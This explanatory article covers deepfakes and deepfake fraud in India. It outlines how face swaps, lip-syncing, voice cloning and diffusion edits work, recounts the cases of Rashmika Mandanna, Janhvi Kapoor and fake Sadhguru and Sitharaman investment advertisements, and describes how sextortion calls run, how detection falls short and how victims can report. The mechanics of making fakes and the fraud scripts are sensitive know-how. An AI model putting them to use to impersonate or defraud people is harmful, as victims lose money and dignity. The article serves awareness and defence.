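# Technical Sagar on deepfakes and deepfake fraud in India

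## The channel and how deepfakes are made

Technical Sagar is a Hindi-language technology channel on YouTube. Viewers of such channels face newer online risks, including deepfakes, which are videos, sound recordings or images made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. In India, deepfakes have made a well-known actor appear to promote a betting channel, and a political party has used them to show one of its leaders addressing voters in a language he does not speak. Methods of making deepfakes differ a good deal, as do the skill and footage they require.

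Searches found no reliable account of who presents Technical Sagar, when it began or how many people watch it. Qoruz, an influencer-marketing platform, lists a Sagar Sinha with 3.4 million YouTube subscribers as of March 2024, but he is a finance educator and motivational speaker, and nothing connects him with the channel. The audience for technology explained in Hindi is large. Gaurav Chaudhary's separate channel, Technical Guruji, had 23.7 million subscribers on 2 November 2026, according to vidIQ, a YouTube analytics company. His subjects include how wifi works and what is inside a smartphone, according to Entrepreneur.

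No Technical Sagar video about deepfakes has come to light, nor has a transcript or press report of one. Since it is unknown what the channel has told its viewers about them, an explanation of deepfakes has to come from other sources.

### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" joins "fake" to "deep learning", the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. According to Open Magazine's *Damned by Deepfakes*, it reached the public in 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic images of celebrities made with the technology. The next year, the American media company BuzzFeed used freely available software to make a fake video of Barack Obama warning against such impersonation. In India, after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna appeared, the government restated that making deepfakes could lead to three years in jail.

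Published definitions of deepfakes differ somewhat. *Tech tools to fight deepfakes* (2024), an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras's science magazine *Shaastra*, defines them as any text, sound or picture that someone has digitally altered to create a false narrative, which would include a photograph cropped to mislead. The *Deepfake* page of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM requires the use of artificial intelligence but mentions only video and audio, which leaves out still images. The definition at the start of this section requires machine learning and includes still images.

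Machine learning distinguishes a deepfake from a cheapfake, which is misleading media made by ordinary editing. Examples of cheapfakes include an old flood clip captioned with this week's date, a speech slowed down until the politician sounds drunk, and an interview with the question replaced by a different one.

Real footage with a cloned voice laid over it is a borderline case of a deepfake. *AI-Cloned Audio in Viral Anup Soni Video Promoting Betting Channel*, by the Indian cyber-safety organisation CyberPeace, describes one such clip that circulated on Facebook. In it, the actor Anup Soni seemed to promote a Telegram channel for betting on the Indian Premier League, the country's main cricket tournament. CyberPeace ran an image search on one frame and found the original video on a YouTube channel called LIV Crime. It was a segment of the television series *Crime Patrol* in which Soni explains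 a criminal case. Someone had altered it at about 3 minutes 18 seconds and added an artificial voice that did not match his lip movements.

Two detection programs rated the sound as 100 per cent and 99.9 per cent AI-generated. These figures are the programs' own confidence scores and don't measure how often the programs err. The recovered original is much better evidence that the endorsement is false, but it cannot establish whether a machine or a human mimic spoke the new lines. The main evidence for that is the detectors' results. If they are right, the clip is a deepfake, even though every picture in it is genuine. It would be a cheapfake if a mimic had recorded the same words, though viewers who believed it would have been just as misled.

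The subject of a deepfake can be a willing participant. On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi's assembly election, two videos of Manoj Tiwari, the Delhi president of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), spread on WhatsApp. He spoke English in one and Haryanvi, a dialect of Hindi, in the other, according to a VICE report listed in the Social Science Research Council's *Deepfakes by BJP in Indian Delhi Election Campaign*. His own party had ordered both deepfakes. Tiwari had recorded his attack on the Delhi government in Hindi, and the party hired a local company, Ideaz Factory, to produce the Haryanvi version, according to *And I Approve of This Deepfake*.

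A political deepfake need not fool the person who receives it. Jadoun, who makes political videos, told Open Magazine for *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes* that a party worker will usually know which part of such a clip is fabricated, but might like to keep it and show it to friends and family. The friends and family may not know that part of it is fabricated.

The main change between 2017 and the Indian cases of late 2023 was that more people could make deepfakes. Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Shaastra that there would be far more of this content, that it would be more persuasive, and that anybody could make it. Figures for the growth are rough. Shaastra cites a report by the American company Home Security Heroes that puts the rise in online deepfake videos from 2019 to 2023 at 550 per cent, or six and a half times as many. It also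 cites Sumsub, a firm that sells identity checks, for a tenfold rise in deepfakes between 2022 and 2023. Both firms report growth, but they can hardly be counting the same thing, and both have something to sell.

### Face swapping

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's moving body. The classic method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that work in sequence. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers little by little to reduce a measured error. The first network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called a code, and the second, the decoder, expands the code back into a picture. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, while its code might hold about a thousand. A code that small cannot store every pixel, so training favours codes that keep what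 varies most between pictures, such as the turn of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light.

In the steps below, A is the person whose body appears in the finished video, and B is the person whose face is put onto it.

1. The maker gathers a large set of pictures of A and another of B, usually by cutting faces out of video frames, and lines them up so that eyes and mouths fall in the same places.
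2. A single encoder, shared by both people, turns every picture into a code.
3. Training adjusts one decoder until it rebuilds A's face from A's codes, and a separate decoder until it rebuilds B's face from B's codes. The shared encoder changes in response to both.
4. The maker then takes a new frame of A, runs it through the encoder, and hands the code to B's decoder. Out comes B's face with A's expression, at A's angle.
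5. Software pastes this face over A's in the frame, adjusts the skin tone, softens the edge and moves on to the next frame.

The error that training reduces is the reconstruction loss. In words: encode each picture, decode it with that person's own decoder, compare the result with the original pixel by pixel, and add up the sizes of the differences. Average the totals over all pictures of A, do the same for B, and add the two averages. With $E$ for the encoder, $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the decoders, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ for the number of pictures of each person, the formula is

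$$L = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{x \in A} \lVert x - D_A(E(x)) \rVert_1 \; + \; \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{y \in B} \lVert y - D_B(E(y)) \rVert_1$$

The double bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. If three pixels have brightnesses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the decoder returns 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, these pixels add 0.3 to the loss. The swap is $D_B(E(x))$, where $x$ is a frame of A.

The loss does not include that last expression. Training never rewards a good swap, because there is no photograph of B making A's facial expression at that moment to compare the output with. When the swap works, it is because of the shared encoder. With two separate encoders, a number that meant "jaw open" in A's code might mean "head tilted left" in B's, and B's decoder would turn A's code into nonsense. A single encoder with limited capacity does better by encoding both faces in the same way, since faces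 have similar structures. Many versions also distort each picture slightly before encoding it, then compare the output with the undistorted original. Copying the input then no longer gives a low loss, so each decoder has to supply the correct proportions of its own person's face.

The codes are not guaranteed to line up. If the code can hold too much information, it can carry some of A's identity along with the expression, and the result looks like a blend of the two people. If all the footage of A comes from a dim room and all of B's from sunlit streets, the encoder can treat the lighting as part of each person's identity. B's decoder is also bad at drawing anything its training pictures lacked, such as a full profile or a wide yawn. Actors and politicians are convenient subjects because hours of footage of them, from many angles, are already public. The finished video keeps A's hair, neck,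 hands and build, so the best body double is someone who already resembles B.

The method's main drawback is that each new pair of people requires new training, often for many hours. Later systems avoid this by using a generator trained on thousands of different people. A face-recognition network reduces a photograph of B to a list of numbers representing B's identity, and the generator combines that list with the pose and expression in A's frame. Their loss does score the swap, by checking whether the recognition network recognizes B in the output. A single photograph of B can be enough, and once the computation is fast enough, the method also works on a live video call.

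### Lip-syncing and voice cloning

A lip-sync deepfake keeps real footage of a person and alters only the mouth to fit new speech. Training material is easy to find because the sound and lips already match in any ordinary video of someone talking. During training, software hides the lower half of the face, and a network fills it in using the soundtrack and another frame of the same person. A second network, already trained to tell matching sound and lips from mismatched pairs, scores how well the new mouth fits the sound. Once the first network is trained, the deepfake's maker gives it footage of the person with a different soundtrack.

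Many sounds look the same from outside, which makes lip-syncing easier. The Hindi words *pal* (moment) and *bal* (strength) are nearly identical on the lips, so a network can draw the same mouth for both. The eyes, hands and background in the clip are genuine, so errors can appear only in a small patch of each frame. Lip-syncing would have removed the mismatch that CyberPeace noticed in the Anup Soni clip.

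The new speech can come from an impressionist or from a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person from recordings of them. Most cloning systems separate what someone says from how they sound. One network condenses a recording into a short numerical description of the voice. Training on many speakers teaches it to produce similar descriptions for clips of the same person and dissimilar ones for clips of different people. Another network combines the description with a text and predicts the pitch and tone of the speech moment by moment, and a last stage turns the prediction into a sound wave. A newer design resembles the language models behind chatbots. It cuts sound into small units, takes a short recording as the opening, and predicts which units should follow.

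The input can also be another person's speech. A performer reads the lines, and the software changes the voice but keeps the timing and emotion. This matters for fraud because a performer can act out panic or crying, which are hard to convey through typed text.

The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice has fallen steeply. Training slides from NCERT, the council that prepares India's model school textbooks, describe three seconds of audio as enough. The figure is plausible, since speech researchers had shown cloning from about that much audio by early 2023. A longer sample produces a closer clone, because three seconds capture the general sound of a voice far better than the speaker's habits, such as where they pause or which English words they use when speaking Hindi.

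A cloned voice may not need to be very close to the original to fool a frightened listener on a bad phone line. According to Shaastra, an elderly couple in Faridabad, near Delhi, received a WhatsApp call in December 2023 from a man posing as an American police officer. He told them that their son, an engineer in the United States, had been arrested in a rape case, and demanded ₹46 lakh (4.6 million rupees) for his release. They paid after receiving an audio file of what sounded like their son sobbing. The police thought voice cloning might have played a part. This is only a possibility, because sobbing hides much of what makes a voice recognisable, and an accomplice who could cry convincingly might also have fooled them.

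### Diffusion and the methods of 2026

Diffusion models produce pictures by removing noise. In training, software takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes in a known amount of random speckle $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the picture at a late step is almost pure noise. A network receives the noisy picture, the step number and usually a caption, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, while the user's caption guides the predictions.

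Editing a real photograph requires only a small change to this process. The program can add noise to one region, such as the clothes or the background, and regenerate it while keeping the rest fixed. Or it can add moderate noise to the whole picture, which removes fine detail but preserves the layout, and then remove the noise under the guidance of a new caption. To depict a particular person, the maker supplies reference photographs or trains the model a little further on a few of them. Video models remove noise from many frames together, which keeps a face steadier than the older method of swapping it frame by frame. Shaastra's *Believe it or not* cites tests with Physics-IQ, a Google DeepMind benchmark, in which the video models of the time did poorly on fluids, optics and the mechanics of solid objects despite their visual realism.

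As of 2026, diffusion models and closely related methods are the standard way to generate images and video. Newer face swaps and talking portraits often use them too, and work from one or a few photographs. Voice cloning routinely works from a short sample. An older face-swapping method, which uses a shared encoder with two decoders, is still usable by someone who has plenty of footage and wants to swap one particular pair of faces.

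Software can also alter a video feed during a live call, but reports of such fakes call for some care. The NCERT slides cite a loss of 25.6 million dollars at the engineering firm Arup, where fake executives joined a video conference, and attribute it to real-time synthesis. Prepared clips could have much the same effect in a meeting where the victim mostly listens. A fraudster has little reason to use the most advanced method if an older one will do, and the Anup Soni clip spread even though the lips did not match the speech.

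## Celebrity fakes, false endorsements and sextortion

A false endorsement is a fabricated clip in which a trusted person recommends a scheme, and people who believe it lose money. A sexualised deepfake can humiliate the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Sextortion is blackmail by threatening to publish sexual images of the victim, and it depends on the victim's fear of what other people will think.

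### Sexualised fakes of celebrities

On 9 October 2023, Zara Patel, a British-Indian woman with more than 400,000 Instagram followers, posted a video of herself in a lift, wearing a black outfit. Within days, someone put the face of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna onto Patel's body. A fan page posted the face swap on Instagram, where it drew about 8.2 million views. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, and later the Delhi police dated that post to 13 October, but The Quint, a news site, dated it to 18 October.

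In the first few frames of the video, as the woman steps into the lift, her own face is visible before Mandanna's replaces it. Alt News traced the footage to Patel's account, which had other videos filmed in the same lift. This showed that the woman was Patel, but did not reveal who had altered the video.

Many people shared the clip as footage of Mandanna. She called it "extremely scary" and asked for action before the same thing happened to others. Patel, whose body millions of people had seen presented as Mandanna's, said she was deeply upset and had played no part in making the fake.

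The government responded on 7 November with an advisory to the large social media companies. According to a Press Trust of India report on LatestLY, the government told them to make reasonable efforts to identify deepfakes and reminded them of the deadlines for removing reported ones. The advisory was the second of its kind in six months and restated duties the companies already had.

Finding the maker took longer. After a complaint from the Delhi Commission for Women, the Delhi police opened a case on 10 November for forgery, harming a person's reputation, identity theft and violation of privacy. Within days they were questioning a 19-year-old from Bihar whom they suspected of uploading the video first, as South First's *Delhi Police question Bihar youth in Rashmika Mandanna’s deepfake video case* (2023) reported. In December they had four suspects, but all four had uploaded the video but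 not created it, according to NDTV. Meta, which owns Instagram, had told the police it could not provide details of a deleted account.

On 20 January 2024, after analysing more than 500 social media accounts, the police announced the arrest of an engineering graduate in his early twenties from Guntur, Andhra Pradesh. They said he had made the fake to attract followers to his Mandanna fan page, which grew from 90,000 to 108,000 in two weeks, according to Udayavani's *Wanted to increase followers* (2024). When film stars began to condemn the video, he became frightened, deleted it and renamed the page.

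The Quint's description of the fan page fits that motive. The fake was the first altered video on the page, which dated from 2021, and more deepfakes followed after it drew a large audience. The police also said the man had confessed, according to The News Minute's *Andhra techie made Rashmika Mandanna’s deepfake for followers on fan page*. Indian courts generally cannot use a confession made to a police officer to prove guilt, so a prosecution would need other evidence. Officers recovered a laptop and three phones but said he had already deleted the relevant data.

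Fakes of two other actresses had spread in November 2023. NDTV's *After Rashmika Mandanna And Katrina Kaif, Kajol's Deepfake Video Surfaces Online* (2023) describes an altered still from a fight scene in the film *Tiger 3*, in which a low-cut top and matching bottom replaced Katrina Kaif's towel. The Kajol fake swapped her face onto an English influencer who had filmed herself getting dressed for a TikTok video that June, so Kajol seemed to change clothes on camera. The influencer's own face again showed for about a second.

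NDTV printed the influencer's name, but Das (2023) withheld it in *Video Purporting To Show Kajol Changing Outfit On Camera Is A Deepfake* because the fake involved sexual imagery made without consent. Withholding it seems better, since naming the woman in the original video can send more viewers to her. Das also mentions an X account that had posted many pornographic deepfakes of Bollywood actresses, so the clips that made the news were not the most explicit ones in circulation.

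In the Janhvi Kapoor case of October 2026, someone altered footage of the actress herself, from the song sequence "Chuttamalle" in the film *Devara*, to make it sexually explicit, according to Ruchita (2026) in *Janhvi Kapoor's AI deepfake sparks outrage*. The fake did not require a stranger's body, and it caused outrage even though any viewer who knew the song could tell that the scene was false.

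Much of the reaction resembled that of 2023. Kapoor's co-star Jr NTR promised legal action against those who made or spread the video and asked for strict regulation, according to Prokerala's *Jr NTR tells miscreants who circulated morphed 'Chuttamalle' video* (2026). The actor Chiranjeevi asked the Telugu film industry's trade bodies to set up a committee to support victims, Outlook India's *Chiranjeevi Slams Jr NTR-Janhvi Kapoor Deepfake, Seeks Action* (2026) reported.

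The film-maker Ram Gopal Varma objected that the celebrities had only publicised the video to tens of millions of people. His number is rhetorical, but a famous person cannot condemn a clip without telling people that it exists. Keeping quiet has a drawback too, since the police investigation in the Mandanna case began with a complaint made after the public outcry.

Some celebrities had also begun to sue the platforms. In October 2025 the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan sued YouTube and Google over sexually suggestive manipulated videos of them, according to a Mint article on the digital newsstand Magzter.

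The Kapoor case soon led to another fake. Hindustan Times reported in *Hyderabad police commissioner urges Jr NTR to also take note* (2026) that an AI-generated picture showed Hyderabad's police commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, making an arrest. Sharma's *Hyderabad Police Commissioner Calls Out Jr NTR Fans Over His Fake Image* connects the picture with the altered song. Sajjanar blamed some of Jr NTR's fans and asked the actor to take note. The picture was probably more deceptive than the song video, since anyone who took it for a news photograph could think the police had caught somebody.

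### False endorsements

In January 2024 the former cricketer Sachin Tendulkar warned the public about a video in which he seemed to praise a gaming app as a quick way to make money. Adhikari (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, describes it as one of many Indian deepfakes that advertised fraudulent schemes. Such clips do some damage to the reputation of the person shown, but viewers who believe them lose more.

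One of those viewers was a 57-year-old retired woman in Bengaluru. On 25 February 2025 she came across a YouTube clip of the spiritual leader Sadhguru (Jaggi Vasudev), according to NDTV's *Bengaluru Woman Loses Rs 3.75 Crore After Falling For AI Video* (2025). He seemed to say that he traded with a certain firm and that investing $250 would greatly improve a person's finances. She had never heard of deepfakes, and she followed the link and entered her name, email address and phone number.

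According to the AI Incident Database's *Bengaluru woman defrauded out of Rs 3.75 crore with Sadhguru's deepfake video* (2025), a copy of an Indian Express report, a man calling himself Waleed B then contacted her from several British phone numbers. He added her to a WhatsApp group of about 100 members, who regularly posted invented profits and screenshots of money arriving in their accounts. He taught her to trade over Zoom, with a second instructor filling in for him, and had her install a trading app called Mirrox. As she transferred money to the bank accounts they gave her, the app showed impressive returns.

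By 23 April she had sent them ₹3,75,72,121 (about 37.5 million rupees), according to Deccan Herald's *Sadhguru invested in online firm* (2025). When she tried to withdraw her profits, the fraudsters asked for processing fees and taxes. Such a fee looks small to someone who believes that paying it will release a fortune. She refused to pay, and they stopped replying. She did not go to the police until September, and an officer said that recovering the money would be difficult.

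The deepfake brought her to the fraudsters. Over those eight weeks, they persuaded her to pay by using the instructors, the WhatsApp group and false numbers on a screen, none of which needed machine learning. She lost about $425,000 by the database's conversion, roughly 1,700 times the advertised $250 (about ₹22,000). Sadhguru's name mattered most at the start, when she had to decide whether to give her phone number to a company she did not know.

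After Sadhguru went to court, the Delhi High Court in June 2025 protected his personality rights, meaning his control over the use of his name, face and voice, against websites that used AI to impersonate him, The News Minute's *Bengaluru woman loses Rs 3.75 cr to scamsters who used AI video* reports. The woman had lost her money weeks before the ruling.

Similar frauds involve small sums. Adhikari found Facebook advertisements in which deepfakes of Sadhguru, the industrialist Ratan Tata and several actresses sent viewers to the Telegram channels of supposed investment managers. The managers' photographs came from the social media accounts of an actress and several lifestyle bloggers. One channel had 120,331 subscribers.

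A law student in Kolkata paid ₹2,000 to a channel run in the name of "Laila Rao". The channel then asked for ₹3,000 to release her money, and later another ₹5,000. She paid both and lost all ₹10,000. The complaints Adhikari found on one consumer website against four such names add up to at least ₹11.3 lakh.

Some of the promises fall apart under simple arithmetic. Factly's *Deepfake videos falsely shared as Modi, President Murmu, and others* examined clips in which India's prime minister, president and finance minister seemed to recommend an investment platform. One promise was that ₹21,000 would bring ₹17 lakh in 28 days, an 81-fold gain. To find the daily rate, divide the final sum by the first payment, take the 28th root and subtract one:

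$$r = \left(\frac{1{,}700{,}000}{21{,}000}\right)^{1/28} - 1 \approx 0.17$$

The ₹21,000 would have to grow by about 17 per cent a day for 28 days. In a bank deposit paying 7 per cent a year, it would earn about ₹113 over the same period. After two more 28-day periods at the promised rate, it would become about ₹1,100 crore (11 billion rupees), so anyone who could earn such returns would not need to raise ₹21,000 from strangers on Facebook.

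Real footage makes the speakers look convincing. Factly traced the footage of the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, to a television interview about the budget on 2 February 2025, and that of President Droupadi Murmu to a speech from January 2023. Neither speaker mentioned the scheme in the original footage. The Quint's *Deepfake Viral as President, Sudha Murty, Fin Min Promoting Investment Platform* describes a related clip with a smaller promise of ₹70,000 for ₹21,000. Contrails.ai, a company that analyses suspected deepfakes, concluded that the clip's makers had used lip-syncing and a voice clone for each speaker.

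Similar entry prices recur in fake investment advertisements. Free Press Journal's *Invest ₹21,000 To Earn ₹1.25 Lakh Daily* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a fake Narendra Modi offered ₹1.25 lakh a day for ₹21,000. Bhatia's *The ‘Sitharaman’ Deepfake Ad Outran Six Government Debunks in Seven Months*, written for a company that sells deepfake detection, found that the entry price in fake Sitharaman advertisements stayed at ₹22,000 from April to July 2026. Bhatia says the promised return meanwhile rose fourfold, from ₹5.5 lakh a week to ₹22 lakh a month, and infers that one operation was testing its advertisements.

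The fourfold rise is a mistake. Earning ₹5.5 lakh a week adds up to ₹22 lakh in four weeks, so the promise had hardly changed. The steady price is weak evidence too, because it is close to the $250 in the Sadhguru clip. Bhatia also points to first contact from British phone numbers, which the Bengaluru woman also reported. One gang could be behind all these frauds, or several could be using the same script.

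Some false endorsements offer gifts and ask for no deposit, so scammers can use them to get personal data from people who have no savings to invest. Before Bihar's state election in 2025, a construction worker saw a video in which Modi appeared to announce free motorcycles. The video combined real footage with a cloned voice. BOOM's *Scammers Are Using AI Modi Cheapfakes to Target India's Poor* reports that people who responded to such advertisements handed over their mobile numbers and details from Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

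Individual losses are better documented than the total. In the cases Bhatia collected from the Sitharaman advertisements, losses run from ₹7.9 lakh in Belagavi to a reported ₹1.07 crore in Pune. A Bengaluru professor in the same collection transferred ₹65 lakh and received ₹3.9 lakh back early on, which would have made the platform look legitimate. A Hyderabad woman reportedly lost ₹71.84 lakh after seeing one of the advertisements in May 2026, according to Resemble AI's *Reported deepfake Nirmala Sitharaman video allegedly dupes Hyderabad woman*. These cases all reached the press, which tends to pick large losses.

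Official totals do not show how much people have lost to deepfakes. According to an October 2025 government document quoted by Bhatia, India's reporting system for online financial fraud had saved more than ₹5,489 crore across 17.82 lakh complaints. That figure is for money saved, not lost, and covers online financial fraud of every kind.

### Sextortion

A common form of sextortion begins with a video call and needs no deepfake. A stranger, usually posing as a young woman, befriends a man on social media or a dating app and soon suggests a call. When he answers, he sees a woman undressing, who may be a recording the caller is playing from another device. The caller encourages him to undress, records the screen, and threatens to send the video to his family and colleagues unless he pays. If he pays, an accomplice may call him, pretend to be a police officer, and demand more money.

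The man is deceived about who is calling, but the footage of him is real. Even if he stays dressed, the recording shows his face beside a naked woman, which may frighten him into paying. A live face swap would let the caller talk with him while appearing to be a woman, but this would add little to a call that only has to last about a minute, especially if the caller blames a bad connection for the lack of sound.

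Blackmailers can fabricate a nude from just an ordinary photograph, such as a profile picture, using software that replaces the clothes with a naked body and leaves the face unchanged. Almost anybody with a photograph online is therefore exposed, even if they have never answered a call or sent anyone an intimate picture. Victims know the image is false, but they fear that a parent, husband or employer may not know this, or may think less of them anyway.

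This kind of blackmail is older than AI image generators. Debt collectors for illegal loan apps in India took photographs and contact lists from borrowers' phones, then threatened to send edited nudes to the borrowers' relatives. Many of those pictures were cheapfakes, made with ordinary photo editing. Machine learning lets people make convincing fakes faster and with far less skill.

Greater awareness of deepfakes could weaken both kinds of blackmail, because a victim can now say that any image is fake, even a real one. But the celebrity cases suggest that denial offers limited protection. Kapoor's fake was degrading even though it was easy to recognise as a fake. A student also has no film stars to defend her and probably no fact-checker to trace the original picture. Mandanna wrote that she could not imagine how she would have coped if the same thing had happened to her at school or college.

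There is no known official count of deepfake sextortion in India. The National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles police statistics, lists extortion and sexual exploitation as separate motives for cybercrime. A sextortion case could fall under either heading, and neither distinguishes fabricated images from real recordings. Many victims never go to the police, because reporting the blackmail means telling someone about the pictures.

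## Checking a suspect clip and reporting it

Indian advice on spotting deepfakes usually combines three kinds of check. *How to identify deepfake videos and audio*, from the Odisha broadcaster OTV, tells viewers to look for misaligned eyes and distorted mouths, run a detection tool if they can, and compare the clip with other sources before sharing it. Looking for flaws is quick but unreliable. Detection tools are more reliable, though they make many mistakes on fakes found in circulation. Tracing the source takes longer but gives the best evidence.

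### Looking and listening for flaws

The best-known test is blinking, which Asianet Newsable's *Deepfakes* (March 2026) still called the easiest check. In 2018, researchers at the University at Albany found that people in early face swaps blinked too rarely, because the training photographs seldom showed closed eyes. Adding photographs of people with closed eyes fixed the problem. The test never worked on lip-sync deepfakes, because the eyes in them are real.

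Head movements are a better place to look. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact says in *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* that the software may make mistakes when a person turns sideways or partly covers their face. A hand across the cheek, for example, hides some of the points the software uses to position the new face. Full Fact suggests slowing the video down. It gives the example of a fake Tom Cruise whose eye glitches as he turns back to the camera. The glitch is barely visible at normal speed but clear at quarter speed.

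Full Fact also recommends comparing the sounds with the shapes of the mouth. The lips have to meet at the start of the Hindi word *paisa* (money), so a mouth that stays open there is suspicious. This check catches crude dubbing, but it misses good lip-syncing and wrongly flags genuine videos with delayed sound.

Flat speech is a weak clue for similar reasons. A voice clone made from typed text may lack breaths or emphasis, but one driven by a performer can have both. Many real people also sound flat when they read from a script.

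Videos generated from scratch can contain physical errors. Shaastra mentions shadows that suddenly disappear and ripples that travel the wrong way across water. Such errors are unlikely in a fake endorsement built on a real television interview, because the room and lighting are real.

Forwarding a clip makes all these checks harder. Messaging apps compress video, which blurs the edges of the face and the inside of the mouth. That can hide the flaws in a fake and add flaws to a real clip. Priyanka Singh, interviewed for the University of Queensland's *How to spot a deepfake video*, said that even experts sometimes struggle to tell real from fake without technical tools.

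In 2024, Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers on how well people recognise deepfakes. Average accuracy was about 56 per cent, and the margin of error included 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Training and other aids raised accuracy to about 65 per cent. The studies used generators that are now several years old, so people may well do worse today.

In a more recent test, in mid-2026, the British consumer organisation Which? (2026) showed members of the public a selection of real and fake videos, and 70 per cent of them failed to identify every one correctly. They could still have been fairly good at judging each clip, because someone who is right about each clip 80 per cent of the time would get five out of five only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). However, the participants knew that some of the videos were fake, and people scrolling through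 Facebook get no such warning.

### Detection tools

A detection tool is usually a neural network, trained on real and fake examples, that scores how likely a clip is to be fake. Some tools look for traces that a generator leaves in the pixels, and others look for mismatches between the sound and the lip movements. Shaastra's *Tech tools fight deepfakes* describes one that looks for signs of blood flow, which slightly changes how much light different parts of a real face absorb. It also describes FakeBuster, which the Indian Institute of Technology Ropar released in 2021 to check whether the people on a video call are real.

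Detection tools can pick up patterns too faint for a viewer to see. They fail when compression wipes out these patterns, or when a new generator leaves patterns that differ from those in the training examples. A detector that does very well on old fakes can therefore do badly on new ones.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) measured that gap using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images gathered from social media and from users of a detection platform. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The study ran leading open-source detectors on it and compared their AUC with their results on earlier benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

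AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. A detector whose score halved from 0.96 to 0.48 would be about as useful as tossing a coin. Commercial tools and detectors given extra training on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. People tend to upload clips they already doubt to a detection platform, so this collection may be harder to judge than the clips people usually watch, but it is probably close to what a worried viewer would want to check.

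Later tests found similar problems. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The paper also reports that the best detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on Chameleon, a set of images that had fooled people. It adds that simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors in a benchmark by Sumsub, an identity-check firm.

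Even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Take an invented example in which a viewer sees 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, and is right about 60 per cent of the fakes and 60 per cent of the real clips. The viewer flags 30 fakes, but also 380 of the 950 real clips. The share of flagged clips that are fake is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 50}{0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 950} = \frac{30}{410} \approx 0.07$$

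or about 7 per cent. Any clip had a 5 per cent chance of being fake before the viewer looked at it, so the viewer's suspicion adds very little. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time would flag 45 fakes and 95 real clips, and about a third of its warnings would be correct.

The numbers are very different when most of the clips are fake. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 advertisements in which a minister promises quick riches are fabricated. The same viewer would accept 420 of them as genuine, and 360 of those would be fake, so looking real is hardly any reason to trust such an advertisement.

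### Checking the source

Most deepfakes of famous people start from footage that is already public. A viewer can screenshot a clear frame and run an image search on it, as CyberPeace did with the Anup Soni clip. If the search finds an older video with the same clothes and background but different words, the viewer doesn't need to look for flaws in the clip. Searching several frames makes a match more likely, because one blurred frame may match nothing.

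The search can fail when a video was generated from scratch and has no original, when the original footage is private and won't appear in a search engine, or when copies of a popular fake crowd out the source. Even if the search finds an older version, that version could be the altered one. A full-length recording on a broadcaster's own channel is better evidence of the original than an undated repost.

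Training slides for teachers by Sofia, of Lady Doak College in Madurai, recommend checking the context too. Warning signs include behaviour that doesn't fit the person's known values, a lack of coverage by trusted news outlets, and several versions of a video with different captions. Checking news coverage works well for dramatic claims, but less well for dull ones that no reporter would cover. If the finance minister had guaranteed an 81-fold return, newspapers across India would have reported it.

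A large following is poor evidence that a channel is genuine. BOOM's *Indian journalists sound alarm over their AI clones on YouTube* describes a channel with 2.15 million subscribers that used an AI voice of the news anchor Sudhir Chaudhary to announce daily gold prices. The prices differed significantly from market rates, so a viewer could have found the error by looking up the price of gold, without having to judge whether the voice was real.

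The person's verified account is worth checking, especially for a denial, but celebrities do not deny every fake, and a party may post a deepfake of its own leader, as the BJP did with Manoj Tiwari. If the clip promotes an investment, it is more useful to check whether the firm is licensed, because a real endorsement of an unlicensed firm would be no safer than a fake one. India's securities regulator, SEBI, publishes registers of the brokers and advisers it has approved.

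The best way to check a private call is to hang up and ring the person on a number already saved. Techlomedia's *Unmasking Deepfakes* mentions a retired Coal India executive in Kerala who lost ₹40,000 after someone who looked like an old friend asked for money on a video call. Calling the friend's usual number would very likely have exposed the fraud, however good the fake was, because the fraudster controlled only the incoming call.

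Calling back doesn't work if the fraudster has taken over the friend's phone or account. The friend may also not answer, and fraudsters often prepare for this by claiming that the police have confiscated the phone. Families can agree on a code word in advance, or ask about something that has never appeared online.

### What a victim can do

The order of the steps matters most when money has already left the account.

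1. Keep the evidence. Save the clip's web address, the chats, phone numbers, account names and payment receipts. This can wait until after the phone call if the payment has only just gone through, but it shouldn't wait for days, because an uploader may delete the account, as happened in the Mandanna case.
2. Stop paying. A fee to release profits tends to lead to another fee, and a blackmailer who receives money learns that the victim will pay.
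3. Call 1930, the national helpline for online financial fraud, and then the bank. The Akancha Srivastava Foundation's *How to report cyber crimes in India* advises having the name of the bank or payment app ready, along with the date and the transaction ID or UTR number, the reference that a bank gives to a transfer.
4. File a complaint at cybercrime.gov.in and keep the 14-digit acknowledgement number, which a victim needs later to claim a refund. The portal also takes complaints from people who have lost no money, including victims of sextortion.
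5. Ask the platform to remove the clip. A person shown in a fake should report it as impersonation or as a sexual image, because those complaints have the shortest deadline.
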